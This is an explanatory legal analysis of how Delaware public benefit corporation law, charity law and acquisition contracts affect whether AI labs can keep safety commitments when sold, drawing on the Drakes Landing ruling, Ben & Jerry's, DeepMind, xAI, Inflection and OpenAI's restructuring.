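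Two of MPower's lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to fill the gap. They already held $108.9 million of its debt and about 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of the nine directors, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). They first offered $15 million. On 30 January, one day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and asked for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.04 each. The conversion price later rose to $2.25, about 85% below the $15.50 that investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would give the two lenders nearly 85% of the company.

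The board accepted the outline on 31 January, with Tilden Park's two directors standing aside, but remained free to look for a better deal. In February it set up a special committee of three directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, told the adviser to look for similar funding that would dilute the other shareholders less, and invited competing bids by mid-March. One group of existing shareholders proposed an alternative, though their later complaint left out important details of the proposal.

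Also in mid-March, shareholders with more than half of MPower's stock objected in writing and demanded a vote, which the company's lawyers and chief executive had also recommended. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without one. Shareholders normally vote on a merger, but this was a loan with a conversion right, and the plaintiffs never alleged that MPower's governing documents required a vote. Under the final agreements, MPower borrowed $28.125 million, and the lenders gained the right to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board, and to veto mergers, new debt, new shares, and changes to the certificate or management.

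Holders of about 30% of the stock sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties, mainly by not searching hard enough for a better deal. They also accused the lenders of aiding and abetting that breach, which means knowingly taking part in it. Both sides agreed that the deal would have triggered enhanced scrutiny under *Revlon* if MPower had been an ordinary company. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file it again.

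### Why the Revlon duty gave way

Cook began by asking whether *Revlon* created a standard of conduct for directors or a standard of review for judges, and found Delaware's past decisions "less than clear" on this. The Delaware Supreme Court has denied that *Revlon* created any new duty, but it has also repeatedly referred to a Revlon duty to get the best value reasonably available.

Cook reasoned that if *Revlon* is a standard of conduct, it cannot apply to a PBC. Directors cannot treat the sale price as their "primary objective" while obeying a statute that requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against two other interests. The plaintiffs conceded that a PBC would need a "modified" version of the rule. Cook cited Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who had concluded that the PBC statute removes *Revlon*'s exclusive focus on value for shareholders.

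The argument for keeping *Revlon* as a standard of review is stronger. Judges look closely at sales of control partly because directors may have private reasons to prefer one buyer, such as a promised job or, as at Revlon, escape from a lawsuit. PBC directors can have the same reasons. Cook wrote that a change of control still has "enormous implications" when the company is a PBC, and he sketched a test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", in which a court would ask whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether Delaware should adopt this test, because he could dismiss the case under the safe harbour, but he added in a footnote that the complaint would "almost certainly" have failed it.

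### How the safe harbour ended the case

Cook put the burden on the plaintiffs to allege specific facts from which a court could reasonably infer that the committee's decision fell outside section 365(b). They had conceded that all three committee members were disinterested and independent, so they had to show that the decision was uninformed or that no sensible person would have approved it.

The statute does not define "informed". Under the business judgment rule, the plaintiffs would have needed to allege gross negligence, and they admitted they could not. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would have needed to allege that the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable. Cook did not choose between the two tests because the complaint failed both. The plaintiffs challenged only the search for other financing, which concerned the shareholders' money, and alleged nothing about what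 the committee knew of the students, the other people MPower affected, or its public benefit. They later argued in a brief that the committee had not balanced these interests at all, but gave no supporting facts. Cook pointed out twice that they could have used their right to inspect the company's books and records before suing.

He treated the "sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, which requires a deal so one-sided that the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower got cash it urgently needed, and the plaintiffs had not tried to allege waste.

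Cook suggested that plaintiffs under enhanced scrutiny must show an unreasonable failure to become informed about all three interests, which could badly weaken the balancing requirement. Morrison Foerster point out that, on this reading, directors might defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three. A lab's board could then spend months studying the price, never ask what a buyer would do with its models, and still count as informed. A later court probably would not go so far if a complaint directly alleged that the directors had ignored safety, because section 365(a) requires them to balance three interests, and it is hard to see how they could do that while knowing about only one.

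The safe harbour also defeated the claim against the lenders. An exculpation clause spares a director from paying damages, but the director has still breached a duty, so someone who knowingly helped may still be liable. But under section 365(b), a director who qualifies is "deemed to satisfy" the duty, so there is no breach for anyone to have aided. Gibson Dunn advises buyers and lenders to consider this when they assess the risk of a lawsuit, though it notes that a buyer could still face a claim based on its own separate duties.

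The same logic should make it harder to stop a deal. A judge can block a sale despite an exculpation clause, because the directors have still breached a duty. When the safe harbour applies, a shareholder seeking an injunction has no such breach to rely on. This protects a sale to a buyer who intends to scrap the safety policy as much as a sale to a careful one.

### How much the ruling settles

In *Drakes Landing*, one trial judge decided whether a complaint was good enough to proceed. The judge heard no witnesses and made no findings about what the committee had considered. The plaintiffs had conceded the two points that shareholders usually fight hardest over, disinterestedness and gross negligence, and had not asked for the company's records. A better-prepared complaint could fare differently. No published reports of an appeal or a later ruling on the same question had appeared by early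 December 2026.

Lawyers also disagree about how much of the ruling binds later judges. Cooley (2026) describe the rejection of the *Revlon* duty as a holding. Morrison Foerster call it an important signal that does not bind future courts, because Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbour and did not rely on what he had written about *Revlon*. That is a fair point about precedent, but it probably makes little difference to the outcome of the next case, because the *Revlon* duty plainly conflicts with the words of section 365(a). A judge who wanted to restore the duty to get the best price would have to explain why those words do not rule it out.

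A larger gap concerns controlling shareholders, who have enough votes or influence to decide what a company does and can owe duties of their own. Section 365(b) protects directors' decisions. Cook did not consider whether the two lenders were controlling shareholders, or what they would then have owed the other shareholders. This would matter at a lab whose largest shareholder wanted to sell or to buy out everyone else.

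The ruling may also affect ordinary companies. In 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation law, which now protects many deals that a disinterested board majority or committee approves in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook said he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the committee under this section too. Greco and Guarnera infer that the section may now protect sales of control by ordinary companies that would otherwise face enhanced scrutiny. If so, an ordinary board faces less legal risk than before if it searches carelessly for the best price. It would still be at risk if it deliberately took the lower of two equally certain bids to protect the public, since a court could find that it had not acted in good faith.

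### The two bids, if the lab is a PBC

Suppose the lab is a PBC, and one buyer offers $100 a share and will keep its safety policy, while another offers $110 and will drop it. The directors may accept the $100 offer. They should find out how likely each deal is to close, what each buyer plans to do with the models, and whom those plans would affect. They should also exclude from the decision anyone who has been promised a job by a buyer. Shareholders would receive $10 billion instead of $11 billion, a difference far too small to count as waste.

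The directors can also be honest about their reason. If a board said openly that it had accepted $1 billion less for the sake of safety, that statement would be the best evidence against it at an ordinary company, but in a PBC's minutes it would be evidence that the board had done what section 365(a) requires. Cooley considers this freedom most useful when bids "differ on more than price", and advises boards to record at the time how they weighed all three interests.

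How far below $110 the directors could go depends on the question that Cook left open. If the safe harbour requires only that directors avoid gross negligence and waste, they could probably accept $60, since a $6 billion sale is unlikely to count as waste. If courts adopt PBC enhanced scrutiny, giving up 9% of the price to keep a serious safety policy looks easy to defend, but giving up 45% might fall outside the range of reasonableness. To justify the larger discount, the directors would need strong evidence that the lower bidder would be safer.

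The shareholders might still reject the deal, as they might at an ordinary company. If the deal is a merger that needs their approval, they can vote in their own financial interest, because the balancing requirement applies only to directors.

The directors could also accept the $110. They might decide that $1 billion for shareholders outweighs a policy the lab could have rewritten anyway, or that the richer buyer has better security. This is easier if the certificate defines the public benefit broadly. If it refers to AI that is good for humanity, a buyer who plans to release models faster can argue that this will bring people cures and cheaper services sooner, and the directors may believe it. Members of the public could not challenge the decision. Shareholders who cared about safety could sue if they owned enough stock, but they would have to show that the directors were uninformed or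 conflicted, or that no sensible person would have taken the higher price, which is nearly impossible to prove.

The board could also turn down both offers, though the law is less certain on how it may defend itself against a persistent bidder. Some lawyers call the PBC form a "sweet pill", a built-in defence against unwanted buyers. Morrison Foerster describe a version in which directors may be required, not just permitted, to refuse a higher bidder who will not support the mission. *Drakes Landing* fits well with permission to refuse but not with a duty to do so, because the safe harbour would also protect informed and disinterested directors who said yes.

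Before the ruling, Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reported that the law professor Jens Dammann was "fairly confident" that *Revlon* did not apply to PBCs, while Michael Dorff, another law professor, warned that nobody had litigated the point. Cook has now supported Dammann's prediction about sales. But MPower's board was accepting a deal rather than resisting one, so no court has yet decided whether a PBC can use a poison pill to protect its mission. Craigslist lost its pill because an ordinary company can use one to defend its culture only if that culture produces some value for shareholders. A PBC could reply that its certificate also commits it to another purpose, and that its investors knew this when they bought their shares.

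### Is permission enough?

Strine thought the PBC addressed a real weakness in ordinary company law. According to Cydney Posner's summary of his 2014 article, he found the idea that ordinary directors are already free to put other people's interests ahead of shareholders' naïve and largely ineffective, and saw the PBC as a better route. *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"* (Strine, 2014) argued that benefit corporation statutes could change the accountability structure within which managers work. On this view, directors who want to act well need a law that stops shareholders from punishing them for it.

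The lawyers who welcomed *Drakes Landing* mostly share that view. Simmerman and colleagues expect informed and disinterested PBC boards with a rational purpose to have significant protection and flexibility. Wachtell Lipton (2026) went further, writing that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. They can, and section 365(a) does require it, but the duty is very hard to enforce because the people it is meant to protect cannot sue and the shareholders who can sue face the safe harbour.

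Critics think that letting directors weigh interests other than shareholders' does not address the real problem. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied mission guardians at AI companies with Idan Reiter, argues that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC does not fix the underlying problem with its governance, according to Fortune (2026). The sale of Twitter gives this view some support. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo concluded that Twitter's leaders chose to disregard the interests of employees and users. Directors who willingly make that choice would not act differently just because the law allowed them to protect those interests.

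MPower is weak support for the optimists too. The committee approved the deal over the written objections of shareholders with most of the stock, and the deal would give control to two lenders that Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* describes as hedge funds. The committee had not turned down a higher bid to protect students. Cooley notes that MPower won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed that the committee had balanced anything. The deal may have been good for the students, since a lender that runs out of money cannot help them, but the committee did not have to show this to win.

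Still, the critics' argument is weaker for a sale than for the daily running of a company. A board that wants to delay a risky model hardly needs the PBC form, because the business judgment rule already protects that decision at an ordinary company. But when an ordinary company is sold for cash, the Revlon duty prevents its board from accepting a lower price to protect public safety. The PBC form removes that obstacle, but this helps only if the directors want to put safety ahead of price, so it matters a great deal who appoints them.

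A company can also adopt a stricter rule in its certificate. OpenAI Group's certificate already requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Another PBC could use the exception in section 365(c) to state in its certificate that failing to balance counts as disloyalty or bad faith. Directors who ignored the public benefit would then lose the exculpation clause's protection from damages, although shareholders would still have to overcome the safe harbour to prove a breach.

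## What happened to mission promises when earlier companies were sold?

When a buyer acquires every share in a company, the company becomes a wholly owned subsidiary. Under Delaware law, its directors must then manage it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Anadarko* (1988), cited in van den Hoek's *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025). In the 2006 *Trenwick* case, Leo Strine, then a trial judge, wrote that wholly owned subsidiaries are expected to operate for their parents' benefit because "that is why they are created".

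The directors of a newly acquired lab could not keep a safety policy that the parent had decided to drop, and the parent could replace them if they tried. As the only shareholder, the parent could also vote to remove a safety clause from the lab's certificate of incorporation. The balancing requirement of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would be little obstacle, because only shareholders can enforce it. Apart from statutes, the best protection after a sale is a contract that an outsider can enforce, or a right that the sellers kept for someone other than the buyer. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's relied on both for 25 years.

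### Did the law force Ben & Jerry's to sell?

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and gave it a social mission alongside its commercial one. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and bidders were interested. Cohen and a group of investors proposed to take the company private at $38 a share. Unilever, the consumer goods company, offered $43.60, nearly 15% more, and the board accepted in April 2000.

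Campaigners for benefit corporations have often described the sale of Ben & Jerry's as one that the law forced on unwilling directors. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz dispute that account in *The Truth About Ben and Jerry's* (2012). Two facts in Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) support them. The founders controlled the company through a dual-class share structure, which gave them more votes than their investment alone would have. From 1998, Vermont also expressly let directors of public companies consider the interests of employees, customers and the community, and whether a company's "continued independence" might serve those interests best.

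Directors in Vermont thus had more freedom than the Revlon duty allows in Delaware, but accepting Cohen's lower bid would still have been risky. Cohen was a founder and director, so shareholders could have accused the board of favouring one of its own, and a law about employees and communities would not have been a defence to that accusation. Refusing both bids would have been easier to defend. The board sold under financial pressure and some legal risk, but the law did not require it to sell.

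### What Unilever agreed to

According to van den Hoek, Ben & Jerry's board used the sale to bargain for the company's mission, insisting that any buyer recognise it and create an independent board to oversee it. Unilever stood out from other bidders partly because it was willing to agree.

The merger agreement and related documents gave Ben & Jerry's an eleven-seat board with limited powers. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked it to. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block any use or licensing of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations, and it appointed the chief executive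 after consulting the board. It also promised $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, and at least ten years of further donations.

For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the independent directors, they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy and contradict the mission, and Unilever kept it open. If so, the board's objection changed an expensive operational decision, which is more than most social missions achieve inside a multinational.

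But the agreement had no rule for decisions that concerned both the mission and operations. Van den Hoek also found no clause that clearly required a later owner to keep the independent board, and no provision for a spin-off, in which a parent separates a business into a new company owned by the parent's shareholders.

### The dispute over Israel

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there, and Israeli law forbids businesses from refusing customers because of their location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors publicly objected that they had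 not agreed to this.

At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Fried and Reiter emphasise that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short time, but they also report that it had just published disappointing results, so it is unclear how much of the loss the boycott caused.

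In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from Zinger by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's independent board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees opposed, but Unilever told Fortune (2022) that "the deal has already closed". The merger agreement said that a breach would cause irreparable harm and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. A federal court in New York still refused one in August 2022 because it found the threatened harm too speculative. A lab that negotiates a similar clause can't count on a judge to enforce it, and would be safer with a right to advance notice.

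Fried and Reiter argue that the board had no power to end the licence, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and because its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) The board also had a reasonable case under the documents, because the mission statement mentioned eliminating injustice in "international communities" and the power over the trademark expressly covered licensing. No court settled the question, because the two sides reached a confidential agreement in December 2022.

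A separate ruling suggests that the Ben & Jerry's board could do little without Unilever's cooperation. Investors had sued Unilever for failing to disclose the board's 2020 decision to leave a market. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott* reports that the judge ruled Unilever did not have to disclose the decision then, because Unilever still had operational control over whether to carry it out. The staff who would have had to carry it out reported to Unilever's chief executive.

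### The owner replaces the board

The settlement led to another lawsuit. In November 2024 the independent directors accused Unilever of stopping Ben & Jerry's on four occasions from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza (Fortune, 2024), and of threatening to dismantle the board. They also said Unilever had withheld money due under the settlement, including payments to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever denied the claims. In March 2024 an arbitrator had already found that Unilever's refusal to fund two of Mittal's choices was reasonable. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the foundation, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's that September and said Unilever had destroyed its independence.

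Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands in December 2025, and Ben & Jerry's passed to a new company, Magnum. The merger agreement still said that the owner "shall not" remove an independent director without a written request from a majority of the independent directors, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). But Magnum changed the rules on who could serve, introducing a nine-year term limit and requiring directors to sign its code of conduct. The limit counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the code. By late January 2026, six of the eight sitting directors had gone, and the two who remained were linked to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum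 Feud* (2026).

Van den Hoek had warned that the merger agreement might not bind a new owner. Magnum instead described its changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. An owner that accepts a contract in principle can still empty an oversight board if the contract protects directors from removal but lets the owner change the conditions for serving.

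The former directors and the foundation challenged these changes in court, and on 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, not that Unilever had been free to silence the company. The board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), and did not include suing for Ben & Jerry's. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026) had objected that this reading would subordinate the board's "primary" authority to Unilever. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's powers and the limits on its right to sue, but applied the limits.

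Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. A spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required, but Cohen called them improper.

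Brady (2026) reported in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that on 1 December the lawsuit was continuing and the foundation was preparing to close by the end of the year. Magnum reported that the brand's sales had grown by 9% so far in 2026. Customers have not yet punished the owner for removing the board, though this is only one year of sales.

Much of the outcome in this case depended on the contract, which gave the mission real protection for about twenty years. Most of the directors' claims then failed because the contract gave them no right to sue. The rest of the outcome depended on the owners' decisions. Unilever transferred the Israeli business, and Magnum rewrote the eligibility rules. Unilever defended its conduct by arguing that it had followed the merger agreement, so the outcome did not depend on a duty to maximise profit.

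### DeepMind's terms with Google

DeepMind, a London AI lab, made a similar bargain when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, said in a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

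Google never announced who sat on the ethics board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described an unpublished contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). If the description is accurate, DeepMind's founders had a stronger right on paper than Ben & Jerry's directors, because it covered control of the technology. But outsiders cannot check the contract's wording or who could sue if Google ignored it.

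DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's managers had told staff the month before. The leaders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Instead, a review body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

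The founders had little leverage by then. They had already sold their shares, and DeepMind depended on money from Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's 2019 accounts show a £477 million loss and a debt of about £1.1 billion that Alphabet had written off. To enforce the 2014 terms in court, the founders would probably have had to sue their own employer.

The public promise on weapons was in a separate document, a set of AI principles that Google published in 2018 after staff protested against a Pentagon contract. The principles ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts. On 4 February 2025 Google removed both pledges. Hassabis, by then head of the merged Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement,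 citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead in the technology.

The business judgment rule would have protected Alphabet's board if it had kept the pledges, so Google changed its published principles by choice. The 2014 contract may have restrained Google for some years, but no public evidence shows that it affected the failed talks or the 2025 decision.

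### xAI's change of form

Elon Musk's company xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, before any sale. Musk had incorporated it in Nevada on 9 March 2023 with the stated purpose of having a material positive impact on society and the environment. CNBC, citing Nevada records, reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended its benefit corporation status by 9 May 2024.

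Nevada law did not require the change. It lets directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and society, and does not require them to treat any one group's interests as dominant. xAI also kept making safety promises after giving up its legal duty to weigh the public's interests, but these were voluntary and it could revise them. Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it joined other developers in promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks. It published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version that August.

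In March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it had acquired xAI, which news reports valued at $250 billion. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so minority shareholders might have had grounds to question the price. But a fair price would have resolved that complaint, regardless of what happened to xAI's safety commitments.

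If xAI had still been a benefit corporation in 2026, its directors would have had to consider the public's interests before agreeing to the SpaceX deal. They would probably have approved it anyway, because Musk controlled the company and the public could not have sued. Musk's choices therefore decided the outcome, and dropping benefit corporation status beforehand removed a modest legal obstacle.

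### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

A larger company can also get most of what it wants from a lab without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of the AI company Inflection, including the man running it, Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models, and Inflection's investors made a modest profit. In August 2024 Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and about 30 of its 130 staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The Wall Street Journal put the cost at $2.7 billion.

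Company law treats these deals differently from a takeover. They normally need no shareholder vote, because a non-exclusive licence leaves the lab with its own copy of the models and employees are free to resign. Control of the lab does not change hands, so the duty to get the best price probably does not apply. The board must still act loyally, and a court could scrutinise a deal negotiated by founders whom the other side had promised jobs. But a shareholder who sued over this would be seeking more money, and would have no particular reason to ask for the safety policy to be kept.

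Regulators can treat a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and licensing of its technology together amounted to a merger it could review, but it cleared the deal. The review was about competition, so the decision did not transfer Inflection's safety commitments to Microsoft.

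Inflection, a public benefit corporation, joined the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments in 2023. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left for Microsoft. Both sets of commitments stayed with Inflection, and the researchers who left came under Microsoft's policies. Microsoft had also signed both, so the practical loss may have been small, but hiring the researchers would not have committed a buyer to them if it had not signed them itself.

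After its founders left, Character.AI still had to deal with the consequences of the product they had created. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company, its two founders and Google over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those against Google, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with her and several other families. By then Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Google's licence had not kept it out of court, because the lawsuit concerned harm to a person and did not depend on who owned the company.

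In both deals, the contract determined what the larger company received, and the lab's commitments legally stayed with the lab. The larger company could then choose which safety rules applied to the staff it had hired. A lab could limit that freedom by making its safety rules a condition of the licence, so that a company that broke the rules would lose the right to use the models. It could not attach the same condition to its researchers, who can leave and build a new model elsewhere.

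## Can a charity that controls an AI lab be made to sell it or convert it for investors?

Nobody owns a charity, so no shareholder can sue its directors for turning down a high price. A bidder therefore cannot force a charity that controls an AI lab to sell the lab, and investors cannot force the charity to convert it into a form that pays them more. The directors can do either if they honestly and reasonably conclude that it serves the charity's purpose, but they must get fair value for what the charity gives up. OpenAI's nonprofit faced both kinds of pressure in 2025, from investors who wanted ordinary shares and from Elon Musk, who bid $97.4 billion for its assets.

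### What directors may do with a charity's property

A charity can make a profit but must spend it on its purpose. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, quotes OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which made the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to advancing safe AI research. The certificate also barred the nonprofit's income and assets from benefiting any private person. The nonprofit could still pay salaries and buy services at a fair price.

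Suppose a collector offers a museum twice the market value of a painting. The museum's directors may refuse because they owe their duties to the museum's purpose of showing paintings to the public. A court struck down the Craigslist directors' poison pill because they could not connect the company's culture to value for stockholders, but a charity's directors do not have to make that connection.

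A charity's directors have less freedom than a business's directors to put its assets to a new use. A business can move from cosmetics to software if its board thinks software will pay better, but a charity's existing assets stay tied to the purpose for which it received them. Directors who want to use those assets for something quite different may need a court's permission. Courts usually give it only when the original purpose has become impossible or impractical, and they then look for a new purpose close to the old one.

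State attorneys general enforce these rules on the public's behalf. Donors and the people a charity is meant to help generally cannot sue over how it uses its money, as Latsonas explains. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Either attorney general could ask a court to block a transaction, recover property or remove directors. Under federal tax law, a charity that enriches its insiders can also lose its tax exemption.

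Creditors come closest to being able to force a sale. American bankruptcy law does not let them force a charity into bankruptcy, but they can force a for-profit company that the charity controls into bankruptcy. A charity-controlled lab that borrowed heavily and could not repay might therefore lose its business to lenders, even if its directors objected to the buyer. A lab with no unpaid debts could ignore a bid indefinitely.

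### Fair value is a condition of selling

If a charity sells something worth $100 billion for $60 billion, it has in effect given the buyer $40 billion of the public's money. To prevent this, the law requires the charity's directors to get fair value, which they usually show with an independent valuation, competing bids or both.

A charity's directors must first decide whether selling would serve the charity's purpose at all, so their duty differs from the Revlon duty, which it can resemble. If a sale would not serve that purpose, a high price does not justify it. Price matters because the charity must spend the proceeds on the same purpose, and a low price leaves it less to spend. The charity could accept the lower of two bids if that buyer would do more for its purpose, although an attorney general would want strong evidence that the difference was worth the money.

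The conversion of Blue Cross of California in the 1990s shows how regulators can apply the rule. Blue Cross, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint. In 1993 it sold about 20% of WellPoint to the public for roughly $500 million. The state did not at first require Blue Cross to set aside any money for charity, since the nonprofit still owned the other 80%. Consumer groups and legislators objected that a business built with charitable assets was now being run for investors. The state regulator eventually agreed and demanded that the full value go to charity. When the conversion was completed in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares.

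In this precedent, the regulator did not accept that the nonprofit had kept its charitable assets just because it still held most of the shares. But the foundations got money and no lasting say in how WellPoint treated its customers. That exchange may be acceptable for a health charity, which can pay for clinics with the proceeds. It is much worse for a charity set up to make sure that advanced AI is safe, because even a grant-maker with billions of dollars can't stop a lab it does not control from releasing a dangerous model.

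### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI raised about $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024), and by 2019 it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost about $10 billion. That year it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

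The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, and Fortune (2024) noted that investors would get none of the financial benefits if OpenAI achieved it.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace this structure. The for-profit company would become a PBC with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work in areas like health care, education and science. The plan was close to what had happened at Blue Cross.

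OpenAI explained that investors wanted to back the company but, at the scale it now needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That complaint is the clearest evidence of how well charity law had protected the mission on paper. OpenAI wanted to convert partly because its directors had no duty to investors and were not free to act as if they did; it was not saying that such a duty forced it to convert.

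Former employees objected at once. Miles Brundage, who had led the company's AI policy work, warned of "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that a well-funded nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would give the PBC cover to become a "normal company". Other former employees, represented by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit asking the court to take the limits of the nonprofit form seriously.

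In April 2025 the Not For Private Gain group, which Page Hedley, another former employee, helped to organise, asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. Its main argument was that control over how AGI is developed was so central to the nonprofit's purpose that giving it up would violate that purpose, whatever the nonprofit received in return. If this is right, a fair price could not justify giving up control, just as it could not justify a museum selling the one painting it was founded to display.

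OpenAI's best reply was that a lab without capital would have no influence over AGI either. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* describes a letter in which OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales disagreed, arguing that capping returns at 100 times an investor's money hardly limits fundraising and that the real aim was to escape the mission.

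Both claims go further than the evidence. Investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI under the old structure, so it clearly could raise money. But some of them, including SoftBank, made part of their money conditional on a restructuring, so keeping the old structure would have put some funding at risk. Obsolete adds that the caps would affect investors only if the company did extraordinarily well, so investors who insisted on removing them presumably thought this might happen. The more likely they thought it was, the more the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was worth, and the more the nonprofit should have been paid to give up that right.

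### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025 Musk, his company xAI and a group of investment firms offered $97.375 billion in cash for all of the nonprofit's assets. They asked to examine OpenAI's records and interview its staff before completing the purchase, and set a deadline of 10 May. The nonprofit would have continued to exist after the sale, holding a large amount of cash but no longer controlling an AI lab.

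Very little of that price was for ordinary shares. The nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity in the business, according to 2023 reporting cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). At OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, that stake would be worth about $3 billion. Musk's group was offering the other $94 billion or so for control of OpenAI and the right to profits above the caps.

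The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the bid an attempt to disrupt a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers also questioned whether it was a bid at all. Musk had told the court in his lawsuit that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI halted its conversion, which suggested he cared more about stopping the conversion than buying the lab. OpenAI later countersued and called the bid a sham.

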